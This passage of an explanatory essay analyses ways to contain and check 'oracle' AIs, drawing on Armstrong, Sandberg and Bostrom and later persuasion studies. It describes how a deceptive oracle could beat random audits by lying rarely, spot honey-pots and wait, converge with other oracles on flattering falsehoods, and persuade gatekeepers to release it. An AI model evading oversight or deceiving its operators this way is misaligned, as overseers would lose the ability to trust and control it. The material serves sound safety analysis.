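I_E equals 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the true expected value. A common choice is −(F − o)², where the penalty is the square of the error.

Only cases with erasure affect the reward, so the oracle should minimise its expected squared error in those cases. That error is the variance of F, which the oracle cannot change, plus the square of the gap between o and the average of F when erasure happens. The gap disappears when

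o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Nobody sees o in those cases, so the oracle can't improve its score by persuading people to make the forecast come true. A message that talked its readers into releasing it would also earn nothing, because they would read it only after the reward had been fixed at zero.

Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose from a short list, this design allows answers of any length and several questions at once. Its main restriction is that each question must concern a result that the automatic system can measure without anyone manipulating it, and that still occurs when the answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, they have to test the treatment even when the answer is erased. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could expect this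 and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. A published forecast changed the company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned

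0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

once the oracle announced 6. The network learned only from the erased cases, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because it was predicting what would have happened without them.

A forecast that stayed true after publication would have to satisfy p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. This prediction is self-fulfilling, because announcing it would help produce that profit. The counterfactual oracle would never announce it. Its forecasts are still useful in this example, because each company earns 1.3 times the announced figure, so their ranking does not change. Real investors would not follow such a simple rule.

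### A forecast for people who read it

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, objects that the counterfactual answer assumes nobody reads it, so anyone who has read it knows that it describes the wrong world. People consult an oracle to act on what they learn, so he wants to keep its influence but remove its freedom to choose between self-fulfilling answers.

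The company example has only one such answer, but other questions have several. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will also see the reply. If the oracle announces 10 per cent, they don't invest and the chance really is 10 per cent. If it announces 90 per cent, they invest and the chance rises to 90. An announcement of 80 per cent would also come true, though only precariously. All three forecasts would be accurate, so the oracle's choice among them sets the startup's chance of success. Bengio and colleagues address the same problem in Scientist AI by giving the choice to a separate part of the system, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

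Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a rule people fix in advance. He asks for the smallest set that contains exactly the results people could bring about by acting on the set or any part of it. For simple questions, he restricts the answer to an interval. This interval runs from the result with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value reached by repeatedly updating the forecast, provided that higher forecasts never lower the outcome, small changes in the forecast have small effects, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single values within it. For the company above, repeated updating gives 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report a range from 6 to 10.5.

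The range shows what would happen without the forecast and where repeated forecasts would lead. But it can leave out other self-fulfilling values. In Heitzig's version of the startup example, the chance of success without a forecast is 40 per cent, and his smallest set includes 10 per cent but not 80 or 90. A second rule includes every self-fulfilling value, but its range of 10 to 90 per cent would hardly help the founder decide anything. Heitzig accepts that choosing between these rules is a real decision, but people would make it before the oracle received the question.

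Heitzig's method also needs more knowledge than the counterfactual oracle does, since that oracle can learn by comparing its erased answers with what happened. To find the right set, the oracle in Heitzig's method must predict how people would react to many different reports, even though they will see only one. He leaves open how it could learn to do this.

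## Detecting false answers, and the dangers that remain

An oracle's designers can't be sure that its box will contain it or that they gave it the right goals, so its operators also need ways to notice when something has gone wrong. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider several, which they call "checks and balances".

### Checking answers at random

Operators can pick some of the oracle's answers at random and have experts independently check whether they are right. The oracle must not know which answers will be checked. Suppose the experts check 1,000 answers and find no mistakes. If the oracle gave wrong answers at a rate p, the chance of finding no mistakes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so the operators can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

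That is a good result for honest mistakes, but a deceptive oracle may need only one lie. If it hides one among 10,000 answers, such as a deliberate flaw in the design of its own replacement, experts who check 1,000 answers at random have only a 10 per cent chance of catching it. They would have to check 9,500 for a 95 per cent chance. If the oracle told ten lies, checking 1,000 answers would give the experts about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one. Random checks therefore give a deceptive oracle a reason to lie only when it matters most.

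Punishing the oracle for false answers may not deter it from lying. Suppose it gains G from a successful lie and loses L if the lie is detected. If the experts check one answer in ten, lying has a positive expected value whenever 0.9G is greater than 0.1L, which means G only has to exceed a ninth of L. An oracle that greatly valued escape might lie despite any penalty its operators could impose.

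The experts must also be able to tell whether an answer is right. An oracle that recognised which questions they could check might answer those truthfully and lie about the rest, so the experts would find no false answers.

### Honey-pots

A honey-pot is a forbidden temptation that operators plant as a test. They might leave what looks like an unguarded network connection within the oracle's reach and shut the oracle down if it tries to connect. The connection leads nowhere, so the attempt reveals the oracle's goals before the oracle can do any harm.

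Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom expect this trap to fail against a superintelligence, which would know that nervous builders set traps and would find an open connection inside a locked building suspicious. Even if it only thought a trap was reasonably likely, it could leave the connection alone and wait for a better chance. Tests in 2026 often found that leading language models suspected they were being tested, so the problem has appeared well before the kind of system the paper discusses.

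Passing such a test is therefore very weak evidence that an oracle is safe. Suppose the operators think there is an even chance that their oracle is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would fall for the trap one time in a hundred. After it passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 49.7 per cent. Failing the test would be far more informative. Honey-pots are also easy to set up, so they make sense for early and weaker systems as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

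### Comparing several oracles

Operators could also put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, and reward them for agreeing. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. For example, two friends who have lost each other in a city may both go to the main railway station. Operators would be relying on the truth to stand out in the same way. A question such as "what is the boiling point of this compound?" has countless false answers, and a lying oracle would have no obvious way to predict which one the others would choose.

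But some falsehoods stand out too. If a minister asks whether her economic policy is working, every oracle can work out that she hopes to hear "yes". That answer is as easy to converge on as the truth, and perhaps easier if the evidence is complicated. It is also less likely than "no" to anger her or prompt more checks. The oracles could settle on it without conspiring, as long as each understood the minister and expected the others to understand her as well.

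Building the oracles differently would help expose accidental errors, because unrelated designs are unlikely to make the same mistake. It would help much less against pleasing falsehoods, which depend on the person asking and not on the machine. Comparing answers also works best when they are short. Two honest oracles might write different essays about the same policy, and somebody would have to judge whether the differences mattered. Each extra oracle is also another superintelligence to contain.

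### The people outside the box

All these safeguards depend on people, whom Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom regard as a serious weakness in the system. People make mistakes when they write the code and build the box. Operators who have received good answers for years may come to see the checks as a waste of time, and a group that fears a rival is about to overtake it has a strong reason to drop the checks. The program also remains an oracle only while people keep it confined, and they could connect it to the internet in a minute.

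An oracle could also exploit these weaknesses through social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of machines. "Thinking Inside the Box" proposes forbidding long, undirected conversations. Operators would ask specific questions and read the replies, without chatting to the oracle, debating with it or letting it choose the subject.

Writers on AI risk have often illustrated the danger with a role-play that Yudkowsky devised. Two people talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. One plays a superintelligent AI in a box, and the other plays a gatekeeper who has sole power to release it. If the gatekeeper refuses, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, with $10 and then $20 at stake, and both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for stakes of up to $5,000. In his account, quoted in the wiki entry *AI-box experiment*,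 he won the first of these, lost the next two and then stopped. Another player, Tuxedage, won a game and later lost two, one of which lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words.

These games show little more than that a person can sometimes persuade a confident gatekeeper to release the machine. There were only a few games, and the players chose to take part. The rules keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what worked. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A gatekeeper who gave in released an imaginary machine and lost some money at most. One gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky said he had tried to be indifferent to the stakes because he wanted to see the method. A real gatekeeper would have much more to lose, though perhaps also much more to gain if the machine could cure a sick child.

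The rules also make the gatekeeper do almost everything the 2012 paper advises against. He has to keep talking and decide alone, without consulting a real or simulated committee. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say he has provided one, and under the rules the cure counts as real. The role-play therefore tests a badly run box and offers no evidence about an oracle that gives short answers to a group working from a fixed list of questions.

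### Measuring persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured machine persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. On average, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

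In a further experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and readers could rarely tell them apart.

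This supports the paper's ban on long conversations, but it also shows that moderately short ones are not safe. The coached debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points, and the restricted AI matched them, so the limits removed only about 30 per cent of the AI's effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, telling the AI to be brief cut its side of a conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably weakening the effect. Even a 50-word reply has room for an argument, so operators who want to rule out persuasion would have to limit answers to a few bits, such as a "yes" or "no".

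Another experiment's results look much less alarming. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

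The experiment gives operators a good reason to keep control of the subject. The secret persuader had to wait for its users to raise the subject, but an oracle that could choose what to talk about could turn a rambling chat into the kind of focused argument that moved people by 21 points. The result therefore doesn't show that undirected conversation is harmless or that the paper banned the wrong thing. It does suggest that a passing remark in an answer about something else is a smaller danger, and that a direct question can be risky if the answer is a long case for one side.

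Persuasion outside experiments may be weaker still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people they contacted again five to ten months later.

That is more reassuring about elections than about oracles. A campaign has to change many minds and keep them changed until voting day, while an oracle might need to persuade only one operator, for an afternoon. But nobody in either experiment was asked to break a safety rule they had promised to keep. Persuading someone to do that is probably much harder than changing their opinion on economic policy. Both experiments also tested systems far weaker than a superintelligence, so they can show that a danger exists but not how large it would become.

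If any one of ten operators could open the box, and each had a 1 per cent chance of giving in, the chance of release would be about 10 per cent. Requiring nine of the ten to agree, as the paper proposes for decisions about questions, would make release far less likely if the operators judged independently. It would help less if they all read the same persuasive answer.

### What an honest oracle gives its owners

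Even an honest, well-contained oracle would give great power to whoever could question it, as Bostrom had warned in 2005. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worry that owners would use an oracle to dominate everyone else, and that this prospect would start a race to build one. If full testing takes a year and the nearest rival is six months behind, a group that completes its tests loses its lead. Each group may then cut its precautions, even though all of them would be safer if every group kept them.

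A critic on an internet forum complained that the 2012 paper and several like it discuss only whether people could contain an oracle, and so imply that containment would be enough. Someone replied that every serious researcher in the field already knew it would not be. In the replier's view, disaster would follow if several organisations had oracles for long, and the research was meant to help a single owner use a lead of perhaps six months to make the world safe.

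The complaint goes too far, because the paper does warn about competition and misuse. But it is a fair criticism of the paper's conclusion, which reviews the methods of control and mentions neither. The paper also has no plan for how the first owner should use its lead or how everyone else should respond. The reply makes this gap look worse, since it relies on one group gaining decisive power over the rest and using it well.

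### Advice that helps both sides

Well-meaning owners might try to share the benefits by letting everyone use the oracle. They would then have to decide what it should tell people whose intentions they don't know. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a colleague miserable, yet give much the same information to someone who says a colleague is doing this to them and asks how to recognise the methods. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, published in October 2026, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues asked whether a sufficiently clever adviser could find an answer that helped only the victim.

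Mattsson and colleagues modelled a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Both players know the rules but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI with no such limit publishes advice that both can read. The researchers proved that if the advice lets the defender find her best strategy in every game, it also lets the attacker find his in every game. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can work out his own by solving a set of linear equations. This should be a much easier kind of calculation than finding either strategy from scratch, unless a long-standing conjecture in computer science is wrong.

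The same problem arises with facts instead of calculations in a treasure hunt. The treasure is equally likely to be at either of two places, and each player searches one of them. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and otherwise each gets 1/2.

- With no advice, the players are in the same position, so each expects 1/2.
- If the AI privately tells the defender where the treasure is, she always goes there. Half the time the attacker guesses the same place and they share it, and half the time she gets it all, so she expects 3/4.
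- If the AI announces the place publicly, both players go there, and she is back to 1/2.

An AI can sometimes do better by choosing when to stay silent. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game with four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. The defender averages 1/2 if the AI always announces the situation, but 3/4 if it does so only when her choice matters, because the attacker then learns nothing he can use.

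The theorem applies only to an adviser that must give the defender all the help she needs in every game, and only when the players' interests are completely opposed. It doesn't cover a request for a better malaria drug, because no opponent loses when the patients recover. For questions about attack and defence, though, it means that the oracle's owners must hold back useful advice, help some attackers, or find out who is asking. Leading AI companies already check who is asking when they first release some of their strongest models only to approved users. But attackers can pretend to be defenders, and whoever chooses the approved users gains the power that sharing the oracle was supposed to spread.

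### Minds inside the oracle

The paper also warns that an oracle could cause harm inside the box without anyone outside noticing. To predict how somebody will behave, an oracle may simulate that person, and a sufficiently detailed simulation might itself be a mind. If economists asked how a million people would react to a famine, the oracle might put a million simulated people through one. If those people could feel, they would suffer while the economists saw only a number, and resetting the oracle afterwards would erase them.

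Simulated minds could also act. If the operators ask what a hostile superintelligence would do in some situation, the oracle might have to simulate something very like one to answer well. That mind could work out where it was, then try to bargain with the oracle or deceive it, perhaps by behaving in a way that would get its own message into the answer. Physical containment and the limits on output would still apply to it, but motivational control would not, because the designers shaped the oracle's goals, not those of every mind it might simulate.

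A rule against simulating minds would deal with both problems, but it would be hard to write. The designers would have to say how detailed a model of a person can be before it counts as a person, and philosophers have not settled that question. A strict rule would also make the oracle worse at predicting its readers, and it needs to predict them to avoid misleading them.

The oracle might also have experiences or interests, and confining it could then wrong it. Locking up someone who has done nothing normally requires a strong reason, and the operators would be confining the oracle for what it might do. A serious risk to everyone else may be reason enough, but it would also justify confining the oracle until someone could prove it safe, which might never happen. The harm would depend on what the oracle wanted. An oracle that cared only about its current answer might lose nothing by staying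 in the box. One that longed to leave would be held against its will, and the operators would have the most reason to confine it.
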